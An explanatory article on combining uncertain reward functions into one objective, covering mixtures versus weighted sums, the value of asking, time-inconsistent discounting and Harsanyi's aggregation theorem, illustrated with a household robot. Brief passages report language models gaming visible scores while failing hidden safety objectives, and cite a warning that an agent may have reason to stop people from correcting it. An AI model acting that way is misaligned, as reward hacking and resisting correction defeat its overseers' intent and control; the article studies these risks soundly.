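# Combining Candidate Reward Functions into One Objective: Weighted Sums, Their Many Representations, and Reward Learning

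## Reward functions, policies and uncertainty about the objective

A reward function assigns a number to an agent's behaviour, with higher numbers for behaviour the designer wants more. It is central to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a score and adjusts its behaviour to raise that score. In classical reinforcement learning, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward function is given. This is reasonable in games, where the rules determine who won. Elsewhere, designers often cannot say which reward function is right. They may have several plausible candidates and a rough idea of how likely each is to be the right one.

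An agent in that position has to get from several reward functions to one decision, and the obvious method is to multiply each function by a number and add the results. Stuart Armstrong's *Probabilities, weights, sums* (2020) gives a simple example of an agent that has to maximise 0.5R1 + 0.5R2, where R1 and R2 are reward functions. Each 0.5 could be the probability that the function is the right one, or a weight that fixes how much the function counts. Armstrong says the two readings are equivalent for an agent that will learn nothing more about its objective. The question is harder for agents that keep learning.

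### Histories, policies and expected reward

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), an agent interacts with an environment for a fixed number of steps, n. At each step, the agent picks an action from a finite set and the environment returns an observation from another finite set. The sequence of actions and observations so far is a history, and a history of all n steps is a complete history. A policy gives the agent's probability of taking each possible next action after any history. The environment gives the probability of each next observation, given the history and the action just taken.

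*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the subject with a thermostat, which has all of these. It reads the room temperature, its actions are heater on and heater off, and its target is 70°F. One policy turns the heater on whenever the reading is below 70 and off otherwise. If the room starts at 65 and the thermostat runs for three steps, one possible complete history is on, 68, on, 71, off, 69. The probability of this history is the product of the probabilities of every action and every observation in it. This policy is deterministic, so its actions have probability 1 and the product depends only on how the room behaves.

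In Lambert's version, the thermostat earns 1 at each step when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise, and the sum over the run is the return. Armstrong and colleagues instead define a reward function as a map from complete histories to real numbers, so each run gets a single score. Some writers call this a return function, and Armstrong and colleagues note that their results also hold for rewards that arrive step by step. From here on, "reward function" means a function that scores the whole run. In the thermostat example, the history above scores 3, and a run in which the heater stays off and the room cools from 65 scores 0.

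Scoring whole runs loses very little. Many step-by-step schemes discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below 1 for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the good run is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, which is still one number for the whole run. A rule over whole runs can also do what a running tally does awkwardly, such as giving 1 if the room never left the band and 0 otherwise. The case of a chat model is simpler still, because in the standard training set-up that Lambert describes, one prompt and one answer make a complete episode. A reward function is then just a score for each pair of prompt and answer.

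Chance enters because the same policy can lead to different histories. The expected reward of a policy π under a reward function R is the average score over all complete histories h, with each history counting in proportion to its probability:

expected reward of π = sum over all h of P(h | π) × R(h)

Suppose the boiler fails to light one day in five, and the room then only cools. The policy above scores 3 on days when the boiler lights and 0 on days when it doesn't, so its expected reward is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected reward.

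Armstrong and colleagues let the agent hold a probability distribution over possible environments, which feeds into P(h | π). The formula therefore accounts for uncertainty about the environment, such as whether the boiler works, but not for uncertainty about R. If half the household would like 66 degrees and nobody has specified whose preferences count, learning more about the boiler will not determine R.

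### Why designers learn reward functions, and why several survive

A thermostat with two actions and forty possible readings has 80 combinations per step, and so 512,000 possible histories of three steps. Scoring each history by hand is impractical, so designers write a rule, which can reward the wrong behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to designing the scoring system of a game. The designer starts with a proxy that seems roughly right, the agent finds a simple, unintended behaviour that scores well on it, and the designer patches the rule and tries again. This problem persists in more capable models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports tests on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, small puzzle environments with a visible score and a hidden score that tracks safety. Without any training on the tasks, frontier language models earned high visible scores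 but failed the hidden objective in several environments. Having a language model write the reward function does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) asked one to write reward functions for pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and highway driving. Giving it an extremely detailed description of the intended reward function often brought the result no closer to the target than giving it no description. Designers therefore often learn the reward function from people. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs, a network called a reward model learns to predict scores that fit their choices, and the agent trains against those scores.

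Reward learning rules out some candidates but rarely identifies a single reward function, and some of the ambiguity would remain with any amount of data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that if two reward functions lead an expert to behave in exactly the same way, no number of demonstrations by that expert can distinguish them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a standard family of such cases. Each state is assigned an arbitrary number, and the reward for each step is changed by adding the number of the state the agent enters, suitably discounted, and subtracting the number of the state it leaves. This can make the reward at each step quite different, but the expert's best behaviour stays the same, and so do the data.

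Finite data leaves more reward functions possible. In one version of their method, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep track of every reward function of a given form that agrees with all the comparisons so far. For a new pair of outcomes, they compute the largest and smallest difference in score that any of these functions allows. If one is positive and the other negative, the functions disagree about which outcome is better, so the pair is worth asking a person about. Such disagreement is also easy to find in practice. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained separately on the same preference data. When all ten scored the same answers, the variance of their scores averaged above 4 on each of four test sets, which is a typical spread of about two points. Whether that is large depends on how far apart the models score good and bad answers, but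 the differences were not just a matter of some models scoring every answer higher by a constant amount.

This kind of ambiguity is sometimes harmless. Skalse and colleagues stress that somebody who wants a good policy needs only a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one, so if every function that fits the data meets that condition, any of them will do. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the functions that fit the data have different optimal policies.

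### A robot with two candidates

A household robot can spend the evening scrubbing the kitchen from top to bottom (A), cooking an elaborate dinner (B), or making a simple dinner and wiping the counters (C). Its designers have narrowed the reward function down to two candidates, either of which might be the right one. Under R1 the household cares mainly about cleanliness, and under R2 it cares mainly about food. The designers think the candidates are equally likely, so each has probability 1/2. A probability distribution over candidates is called a mixture, and calling the robot "unsure" about its objective means only that it works with a mixture.

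| Option | R1 | R2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: scrub the kitchen | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B: elaborate dinner | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C: simple dinner, quick wipe | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The robot makes one choice and nothing else happens, so each option is a complete history and each column of scores is a reward function. A is best under R1 and B is best under R2, while C is second under both. A policy can also assign probabilities to the options. A robot that picks A with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3 has an expected reward of 7 + 1.8 = 8.8 under R1 and 1.8 under R2.

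The last column is the average reward function of the mixture. Each entry is the sum of the candidates' scores weighted by their probabilities, which gives 5 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C. This calculation does not determine whether the robot ought to act on the average.

### Adding reward functions and multiplying them by numbers

The average column works as a reward function in its own right because the arithmetic that produced it never leaves the realm of reward functions. For any two reward functions R and R′ and any two numbers α and β, Armstrong and colleagues define the combination history by history:

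(αR + βR′)(h) = αR(h) + βR′(h)

The result gives a number to every complete history, which is all that the definition of a reward function asks. A collection of objects that allows adding and multiplying by numbers in this way, under the usual rules of arithmetic, is a vector space. The most familiar vector spaces consist of lists of numbers, and reward functions are such lists: one entry per complete history. The robot's candidates are R1 = (10, 0, 6) and R2 = (0, 10, 6), in the order A, B, C. Doubling R1 gives (20, 0, 12). Subtracting R2 from R1 gives (10, −10, 0), a reward function that favours scrubbing and penalises the elaborate dinner. The thermostat's reward functions are lists with 512,000 entries, and they add up in the same way. (The algebra is blind to units. It will add a score in dollars to a score in degrees without complaint, and whether the sum means anything is for somebody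 else to check.)

A list of three numbers is also a point in space, which makes it possible to draw the combinations. Mark R1 and R2 as two dots and rule a straight line through both, running past them on either side. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, describe every point on that line with a single number θ:

θR1 + (1 − θ)R2

The point is R1 at θ = 1 and R2 at θ = 0. At θ = 0.5 it is (5, 5, 6), the average from the table, and at θ = 0.6 it is slightly closer to R1, at (6, 4, 6). When θ is between 0 and 1, both weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the point lies on the segment between the two dots. Such combinations are called convex combinations. Probabilities are also non-negative and add up to 1, so the average of any mixture of R1 and R2 lies on that segment.

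Affine combinations also have weights that add up to 1, but the weights can be negative, so these combinations fill the whole line through R1 and R2. At θ = 1.2 the weights are 1.2 and −0.2, and the point is (12, −2, 6), just past R1. At θ = −0.2 it is (−2, 12, 6), just past R2. Option C scores 6 at every point on the line, because both candidates give it 6 and the weights always add up to 1. If the weights add up to something else, the point usually leaves the line. For example, R1 + R2 is (10, 10, 12). With three candidates that do not lie on one line, the convex combinations fill a triangle and the affine combinations fill the whole plane containing it.

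A probability can't be 1.2 or −0.2, so the average of a mixture of R1 and R2 alone never lies beyond the two dots. But 1.2R1 − 0.2R2, which is (12, −2, 6), is as legitimate a reward function as any other. It scores the three options, a robot could maximise it, and a designer could add it to the list of candidates and give it its own probability. Armstrong uses candidates of this kind, such as 1.5R1 − 0.5R2, which in the robot example is (15, −5, 6).

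A mixture and its average are also different kinds of object. The robot's mixture puts probability 1/2 on each of two points, and its average is the single point midway between them, (5, 5, 6). Somebody who knows only the average cannot tell which two candidates the designers had in mind.

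## Why a probability distribution over reward functions acts like a weighted sum

The robot's table has an average column, but so far the robot has no reason to act on it. A short calculation supplies one. Let the candidates be R1, R2 and so on up to Rm, and let the mixture give them the probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pm. The expected reward of a policy π then involves two averages, one over the candidates and one over the histories that π might produce:

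expected reward of π under the mixture

= sum over i of p_i × [sum over h of P(h | π) × R_i(h)]

= sum over h of P(h | π) × [sum over i of p_i × R_i(h)]

The last line swaps the two sums, which is valid because both are finite, and moves P(h | π) outside the bracket because it does not depend on i. The bracket is now the average reward function evaluated at h, so a policy has the same expected reward under the mixture as under the single average reward function. This property is called the linearity of expectation.

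A robot that scrubs with probability 0.7 and makes the simple dinner with probability 0.3 has an expected reward of 8.8 under R1 and 1.8 under R2. Weighting each by one half gives 5.3. The average column gives the same result, 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 6 = 5.3. The two calculations agree for every policy, so the mixture and the average reward function rank all policies in the same order.

Armstrong can read the 0.5s in 0.5R1 + 0.5R2 as either probabilities or weights because each p_i only multiplies R_i in the calculation. The result would be the same if p_i measured importance instead of likelihood. He therefore takes the expectation of a mixture by rewriting every probability as a weight, on the condition that the agent will learn nothing more.

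We could instead judge policies by regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for whichever candidate is right. Scrubbing has a regret of 0 under R1 and 10 under R2, so 5 on average, while the simple dinner has a regret of 4 under both. The simple dinner is again the better choice. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the policy with the lowest expected regret is the optimal policy for the average reward function. This is because the best achievable score under each candidate doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so minimizing expected regret is the same as maximizing expected reward.

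With infinitely many states or candidates, swapping the sums takes more care. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to derive a probability distribution over reward functions from an expert's behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends one of their results to continuous states and actions, provided total rewards stay bounded. This is useful in practice because a network trained to predict rewards by minimising squared error converges, given enough data and a flexible enough model, on the average of the reward functions that fit the behaviour. The network doesn't represent the distribution itself, but an agent that will learn nothing more doesn't need it.

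In one test, the demonstrations showed a simulated robot arm only reaching towards a goal, never picking anything up. Policies trained on the inferred rewards still closed about 82% of the initial distance to the goal, against 90% for policies trained on the true rewards. The method failed mostly when its data didn't cover states that the policy later explored. In those cases the inferred average reward sometimes had false peaks, which made it a bad target even if maximising an average is sound in principle.

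### An agent that can ask

We can move P(h | π) outside the bracket only if the policy produces each history with the same probability whichever candidate is right. This holds as long as nothing the agent observes depends on which candidate is right.

Suppose the robot can ask the household which candidate is right, but loses 1 point for asking, and the household answers truthfully. Under the policy of asking and then doing what the answer favours, the history "ask, hear that cleanliness matters, scrub" has probability 1 if R1 is right and 0 if R2 is right. P(h | π) now depends on i and has to stay inside the sum over i, so the mixture and the average can give different values.

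If a robot is unsure whether its objective is R1 or R2, it can ask and then choose the option that scores 10. Asking lowers its score by 1, which leaves 9. Without asking, it can do no better than the simple dinner, which scores 6. A robot that is certain its objective is 0.5R1 + 0.5R2 makes the simple dinner whatever answer it hears, so asking leaves it with 6 − 1 = 5.

| Robot | Chooses at once | Asks first |
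|---|---|---|
| Unsure between R1 and R2 | 6 | 9 |
| Certain of 0.5R1 + 0.5R2 | 6 | 5 |

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it can learn something before it chooses. For the unsure robot it is 10 − 6 = 4 points, so a question is worth asking if the penalty for asking is less than 4 points. For the certain robot it is zero. An unreliable answer is worth less. If the household's answer is right with probability q, acting on it earns an expected 10q points, compared with 6 for the simple dinner, so with a 1-point penalty, asking is worthwhile only when q is above 0.7. When q is 0.6 or lower, the answer has no value even without a penalty, because the robot would make the simple dinner anyway.

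Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, studied an agent that cannot ask about the true reward function but knows that a human will reveal it later. They proved that the value of the agent's policy splits into two parts, the average reward the agent collects while it waits and how well it can then do by whichever reward function the human reveals. A robot that has already used up the groceries on a simple dinner scores badly on the second part, since it can no longer cook the elaborate one. Their own example is an Uber driver without a passenger who moves to a spot within quick reach of many likely customers.

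If the human has a fixed probability p of revealing the truth at each step, the agent should act, until then, as if the reward in a state s were

(1 − p) × (average reward of s) + p × (average, over candidates, of the best achievable value from s)

with later rewards discounted by an extra factor of 1 − p. At p = 0 only the average reward function remains, which is the result from the start of this section. As p grows, keeping options open counts for more. The model assumes that nothing the agent does can hasten, delay or prevent the revelation, and Turner and colleagues warn that an agent which shares an environment with people may have reason to stop them from correcting it.

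A reader of Armstrong's post objected that a real agent faced with 0.5R1 + 0.5R2 would take an action that R1 and R2 reward differently, measure the reward, and so find out the weighting. The reader granted that probability and weight coincide for an agent that cannot update on experience.

The objection is right about the incentive to experiment. If the robot has two evenings and can see its score after the first, it should scrub on the first evening. That earns 5 on average, one less than the simple dinner, but the score shows which candidate is right, so the robot can earn 10 on the second evening. The total is 15 on average, compared with 12 for two simple dinners. The experiment would also show whether the 0.5s were probabilities or weights, because scrubbing would score 10 or 0 if they were probabilities and 5 if they were weights.

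But the experiment works only if the agent learns what its history scored, and in Armstrong's set-up it never does. Scrubbing produces a clean kitchen but no score. If the household reacts, with praise or with silence, the robot has evidence and his condition no longer holds, so the reader has described a case that Armstrong had set aside. The reader could fairly ask how often real agents meet that condition. Armstrong agreed, in reply to a similar comment elsewhere, that an agent in a learning process will go wrong if it acts as though it were not in one.

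### Attitudes to risk, and scales

Averaging the candidates also treats a guaranteed 5 as equal to an even chance of 10 or 0. Suppose the simple dinner scored 4.5 under both candidates instead of 6. Scrubbing and the elaborate dinner would then have higher averages, at 5 each, but a household that dreads a score of 0 might still want the simple dinner.

One way to represent that dread is to replace every score by its square root. The simple dinner gets 2.12, and an even chance of 10 or 0 gets 1.58. This leaves the linearity result intact, because the square roots are themselves reward functions and the robot can average those. The household's attitude to risk therefore has to be in the candidates' numbers before anybody averages them. (A rule that looks only at the worst candidate is another matter. With the simple dinner at 4.5, it would rank a coin toss between scrubbing and the elaborate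 dinner above all three options, and no single reward function can do that.)

R1 and R2 also need a common scale. If we recorded R1 out of 100 and R2 out of 10, the averages would be 50, 5 and 33, and the robot would scrub.

### Candidates with different time horizons

The robot's two candidates score a single evening. Over longer periods, candidates can also differ in how much they discount later rewards, and their sum can then lack the form that most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for.

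The example comes from Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. Every day, for ever, an agent either works or plays, and nothing else about its situation changes. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives each plan a value:

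| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers tomorrow, so playing once and then working will be best again. If it recalculates each morning, it plays every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

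The sum still gives each complete run one number, so it is still a reward function. But it has no equivalent in the ordinary step-by-step form, with one reward for each action and one discount factor. A problem in that form always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Here there is only one state, so such a policy could not play today and work tomorrow.

The sum violates a property that Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) call memorylessness in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. Memorylessness requires that putting the same first step in front of two plans not change which plan is better. If both plans start with a day of play, working forever after that is better than playing one more day and then working (3.20 against 3.18). Without that shared first day, playing one day and then working is better than working forever (3.20 against 3.00).

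Pitis proves that this is no quirk of the numbers. He assumes that each objective and the combination obey the standard rules for choice under uncertainty, that the combination is indifferent whenever every objective is, that today's ranking of tomorrow's plans agrees with tomorrow's, and that every objective has some influence. From these assumptions he derives two equations:

w1 × γ1 = w1 × γ and w2 × γ2 = w2 × γ

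Here w1 and w2 are the weights of two objectives, γ1 and γ2 are their discount factors, and γ is the discount factor of the combination. Since neither weight is zero, γ1 and γ2 must both equal γ. In the example the two discount factors are 0.5 and 0.9, so no single γ can equal both. When the discount factors are equal, an ordinary step-by-step sum works.

He fixes this by letting the weights depend on the past. Each day, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing one more day first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts working. This requires the agent to keep track of one extra number per objective.

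The remedy also makes the weights differ from the probabilities in a way that Armstrong's condition does not cover. Play starts with half of the total weight, then falls to 36% after one day and 24% after two. If these figures were probabilities, the agent would be growing more confident that work is the right objective, although it has received no evidence. An agent that is unsure which objective is right keeps its probabilities at one half, and must shrink the weights separately to stick to its plan.

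Pitis has reservations about his remedy because it lets the first day's priorities govern every later day. He suggests a compromise in which old weights gradually give way to current ones. If this happens slowly enough, the agent in the example still plays once and then works.

### The sum and the most probable candidate

Maximising the average is different from maximising only the most probable candidate. Suppose the designers think R1 has a probability of 0.55. A robot that maximises the most probable candidate scrubs, for an expected reward of 5.5, instead of choosing the simple dinner, which is worth 6 under either candidate. Scrubbing is the better choice only if R1's probability is above 0.6.

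The two rules sometimes agree, and Armstrong has worked out when. His example is a robot on a row of three squares that can stay put or move one square each turn. One candidate gives 1 point for every turn on the left square, and the other gives 1 point for every turn on the right square. The left candidate has probability 50.1% and the right one 49.9%. Over 100 turns, the expected score is 50.1 for staying on the left, 49.9 for staying on the right, and about 25 for going back and forth, because half the turns are then spent on the middle square. So the robot goes left and stays there, scoring nothing under the right-hand candidate even though the two probabilities differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

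Armstrong argues that this is not a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once somebody optimises for it, although it looks like one. A person who cares only about the right square might have to choose the robot's rule before knowing which candidate will turn out slightly more probable. "Go to the more probable square" gives that person an even chance of 100 turns, for an expected value of 50, while going back and forth guarantees 25. The person would therefore choose the first rule, even though it ignores the less probable candidate, and would object only on learning which candidate that was.

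The argument depends on the robot losing a turn on one square for every turn it spends on the other, and on both candidates being equally easy to satisfy. Armstrong adds a square that gives 0.7 under the left candidate and 0.5 under the right. Its average of 0.60 is higher than the left square's 0.501, so the robot goes there and earns reward under both candidates. In another variation, a square gives 1.5 under the left candidate and −0.1 under the right. Its average is 0.70, so the robot goes there despite the negative reward under the right candidate.

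Diminishing returns change the outcome more. Suppose the reward for a turn on a square starts at 1 and falls as 1/(log n + 1), where n is the number of turns the robot has spent there. The decline is slow. With natural logarithms, the reward is 0.30 after 10 turns and 0.13 after 1,000. Armstrong reports that, for any discounting of later rewards and any probabilities above zero, the best policy now returns to both squares infinitely often.

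A robot can visit a square infinitely often and still visit it rarely. If the left candidate has a probability of 0.9, and we ignore the cost of crossing, a first visit to the right square is not worthwhile until the robot has spent about 3,000 turns on the left. Even so, Armstrong's diagnosis is persuasive. People fear an agent that puts everything into one goal because they think doubling friendship would not make up for losing all fun, and a linear reward function cannot express that.

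The list of candidates can cause worse problems than the linearity of the weighted sum. The right reward function may be complicated, in which case learning methods that favour simple explanations will give it a low probability. It may be hard to satisfy, so that the agent concentrates on easier candidates. Or it may be missing from the list. If the household cares most tonight about not waking the baby, both R1 and R2 are wrong because neither accounts for noise, and the linearity result guarantees only that the robot will do as well as possible on a weighted average of the two.

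### Harsanyi's theorem

Another argument for weighted sums doesn't depend on uncertainty about which reward function is right. The economist John Harsanyi asked how a society should rank policies when its members want different things. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he concluded that it should rank them by a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

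Harsanyi's first premise is that each member's preferences between lotteries (options with uncertain outcomes) satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. Under these axioms, the member can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons are transitive. When the member ranks three lotteries in order, some mix of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Mixing the same third lottery into two others in the same proportion never changes which of the two is better. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that someone whose preferences satisfy these axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of a numerical utility.

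Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain where utilities come from. If you like bananas best and coconuts least, bananas get a utility of 1 and coconuts get 0. If you are indifferent between a strawberry and a 70% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), your utility for a strawberry is 0.7. Utilities defined this way are probabilities, which is why they can be averaged.

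The second premise puts the same requirement on the preferences of the whole, whether that is a society, an impartial observer or a robot. The third premise, which economists call Pareto indifference, is that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the whole.

The household robot can show how a sum follows. Let R1 now be Ann's utility and R2 Bob's, and suppose there is no doubt about either. Add a fourth option, in which the robot does nothing, that scores 0 for both. Compare two lotteries:

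- the simple dinner with probability 0.5, and nothing otherwise
- scrubbing with probability 0.3, the elaborate dinner with probability 0.3, and nothing otherwise

Ann expects a utility of 3 from each lottery, and so does Bob, so by Pareto indifference the robot must be indifferent between them too. Let W be the robot's own utility, set to 0 for doing nothing. Then 0.5 × W(simple dinner) = 0.3 × W(scrubbing) + 0.3 × W(elaborate dinner), which makes the simple dinner worth 0.6 × W(scrubbing) + 0.6 × W(elaborate dinner). Let a be one tenth of W(scrubbing) and b one tenth of W(elaborate dinner). Scrubbing, the elaborate dinner and the simple dinner are then worth 10a, 10b and 6a + 6b to the robot. These values equal a × (Ann's utility) + b × (Bob's utility), a weighted sum that we derived without assuming that the robot adds utilities.

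Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi's own proof relied on an assumption, which he did not state until 1992, that any outcome for one person can occur together with any outcome for another. Later proofs do not need this assumption.

The theorem doesn't determine the sizes or signs of the weights a and b. In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato explains how stronger premises restrict them. If the whole must rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every member does, the weights cannot be negative. If it must also prefer a lottery that is better for somebody and worse for nobody, the weights are all positive. Making them unique, up to a common factor, takes a further condition. Pitis deliberately keeps the weaker premise so that the whole can prefer the opposite of what a sociopath prefers when everyone else is indifferent.

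Positive weights can be scaled to add up to 1, and then they look like the probabilities in a mixture. But when each reward function represents a different person's preferences, a robot can't learn that only one of them is correct. Ann's and Bob's preferences are both real, and no answer from the household could show that Bob's were never the right ones. A robot that serves them both is like the robot that was certain of 0.5R1 + 0.5R2, and should not give up reward to ask. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that acts on behalf of many people and also arrives at a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

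The economist Peter Diamond challenged one of these premises in 1967, arguing that, for reasons of fairness, the combined objective should not obey the axioms of expected utility. If the robot can only scrub or cook, and Ann and Bob count equally, a weighted sum rates scrubbing, cooking and tossing a coin to choose between them as equally good. Many people would say the coin toss is better because it gives both Ann and Bob a chance.

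Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that a different difficulty arises when the members disagree about facts. Suppose the robot could scrub if guests come tonight and cook the elaborate dinner if they don't. Ann thinks guests are 90% likely and Bob thinks they are 10% likely, so each expects a score of 9 from this plan, and both prefer it to the simple dinner, which scores 6 for each of them. But whatever single probability the robot assigns to guests, the plan's expected scores for Ann and Bob add up to 10, and the simple dinner's add up to 12. With equal weights, the robot must therefore choose the simple dinner, against both their preferences.

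Mongin and Pivato report that when two people have different utilities and different probabilities, a group that maximises expected utility generally cannot respect all the preferences they share unless it ignores one of them. An agent that weighs up reward functions avoids this problem because it applies its own probabilities for the environment to every candidate. The household robot would also avoid it if it used its own estimate of the guests to judge what is good for Ann and Bob, as Pitis suggests.

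### What the utilities measure

Harsanyi believed he had justified utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, thought he had proved something weaker. They objected that his sum adds von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which describe how a person chooses between lotteries. Sen saw no reason to treat these utilities as a measure of how well that person's life is going.

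Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show how much this can matter with an example in which utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each have a total utility of 4.47. If one has 10 units and the other has none, the total utility is 3.16. The equal outcome has the higher total utility, but total well-being, which is what a utilitarian cares about, is 10 in both cases. Harsanyi's theorem is therefore compatible with both utilitarianism and its rival prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. Which of the two follows depends on whether people should be neutral or averse to risk in their own well-being.

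Weymark added that the sum is partly a matter of notation. The cube of a utility function ranks every lottery exactly as the original does. If we represent Ann's and Bob's preferences by the cubes of their utility functions, the robot's objective is no longer a weighted sum of these new utilities, although no preference has changed. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities differ from the cubes in that a lottery's utility is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

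Sen also objected that the weights depend on which utility functions one starts with. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answered this with a version of the theorem in which one set of weights applies to all the utility functions that the members might have. This version needs the extra premise that the ranking of two options depends only on the members' utilities for those two options.

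There are two main replies about what the utilities mean. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) begin with a classical utilitarian who ranks sure outcomes by total well-being. They assume this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's premises. They then prove that the well-being numbers must also be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises ends up with a weighted total of well-being. Someone who shares Sen's doubts can still reject the assumption about lotteries, since a prioritarian would say it begs the question.

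Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues instead that the dispute is about words. Before decision theory, she suggests, nobody had settled what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow her comparison with boxes. One box can be twice the size of another in side length, face area or volume, and the word "size" alone does not determine which. If "well-being" was vague in the same way, Harsanyi was entitled to make it precise using lotteries, and there was no earlier, exact doctrine for him to miss. This is a good defence of Harsanyi's use of the word "utilitarianism", but it is less helpful to anyone who measures well-being another way and wants to know whether the total on that measure matters.

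Designers who combine reward functions can leave the ethics of well-being aside, but they still have to ask what their numbers mean. For example, the simple dinner scores 6 under R1. For Harsanyi's argument to apply, a household with these preferences must be indifferent between the simple dinner and a gamble with a 60% chance of a scrubbed kitchen and a 40% chance of the elaborate dinner. If the 6 came from a satisfaction survey, nothing guarantees this. Suppose the household under R1 would instead be indifferent when the chance of a scrubbed kitchen is 40%, and the household under R2 would be indifferent when the chance of the elaborate dinner is 40%, with a scrubbed kitchen otherwise. Then the simple dinner should have scored 4 under both candidates, and the averages should have been 5, 5 and 4. The simple dinner, which the robot has been making, would have had the lowest average.

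## Different mixtures with the same average

Put the simple dinner back at 6 under both candidates. A robot that will learn nothing more should then make it, however its designers wrote down their uncertainty, and they could have written it down in many ways. Armstrong lists four mixtures that all average to 0.5R1 + 0.5R2. The table shows them with the household robot's scores, in the order scrub the kitchen, elaborate dinner, simple dinner. The numbers in the second column are probabilities, and the numbers inside a candidate are weights. (The names in the first column are not his.)

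| Mixture | Probability | Candidate | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 1/2 | R1 | (10, 0, 6) |
| | 1/2 | R2 | (0, 10, 6) |
| Certain | 1 | 0.5R1 + 0.5R2 | (5, 5, 6) |
| Three-way | 1/4 | R1 | (10, 0, 6) |
| | 1/4 | R2 | (0, 10, 6) |
| | 1/2 | 0.5R1 + 0.5R2 | (5, 5, 6) |
| Stretched | 1/2 | 1.5R1 − 0.5R2 | (15, −5, 6) |
| | 1/2 | 1.5R2 − 0.5R1 | (−5, 15, 6) |

Scrubbing averages 2.5 + 0 + 2.5 = 5 under the three-way mixture and 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 under the stretched one. The elaborate dinner also averages 5, and the simple dinner scores 6 under every candidate in the table, so all four averages are (5, 5, 6). The first stretched candidate describes a household that loves a clean kitchen and would rather have no dinner than an elaborate one.

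### When the weights are unique

The four mixtures differ in both their candidates and their probabilities. If the designers fix the candidates, does the average determine the probabilities?

Sometimes only one set of weights gives a particular average. For example, suppose we combine R1, R2 and a third candidate, (0, 0, 10), for a household that only wants a quick meal. To give (5, 5, 6), the weights a, b and c must satisfy 10a = 5 for scrubbing, 10b = 5 for the elaborate dinner, and 6a + 6b + 10c = 6 for the simple dinner. The only solution is a = 1/2, b = 1/2 and c = 0.

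If the third candidate is instead R3 = 0.5R1 + 0.5R2, then putting any probability t on R3 and splitting the rest equally between R1 and R2 gives the average (5, 5, 6). Three of Armstrong's four mixtures have this form, with the same three candidates and different values of t. The even split has t = 0, the three-way mixture has t = 1/2 and the certain one has t = 1.

The general condition for an average to have only one set of weights is affine independence, which means that no candidate is an affine combination of the others. Suppose two different sets of weights, each adding up to 1, gave the same average. The differences between the two sets add up to zero, and weighting the candidates by these differences also gives zero. At least one candidate has a non-zero difference, and solving for that candidate expresses it as an affine combination of the rest, which contradicts affine independence.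 The robot has three options, so its reward functions are points in three-dimensional space, where at most four points can be affinely independent. With five or more candidates, there is always some average that more than one set of weights can produce.

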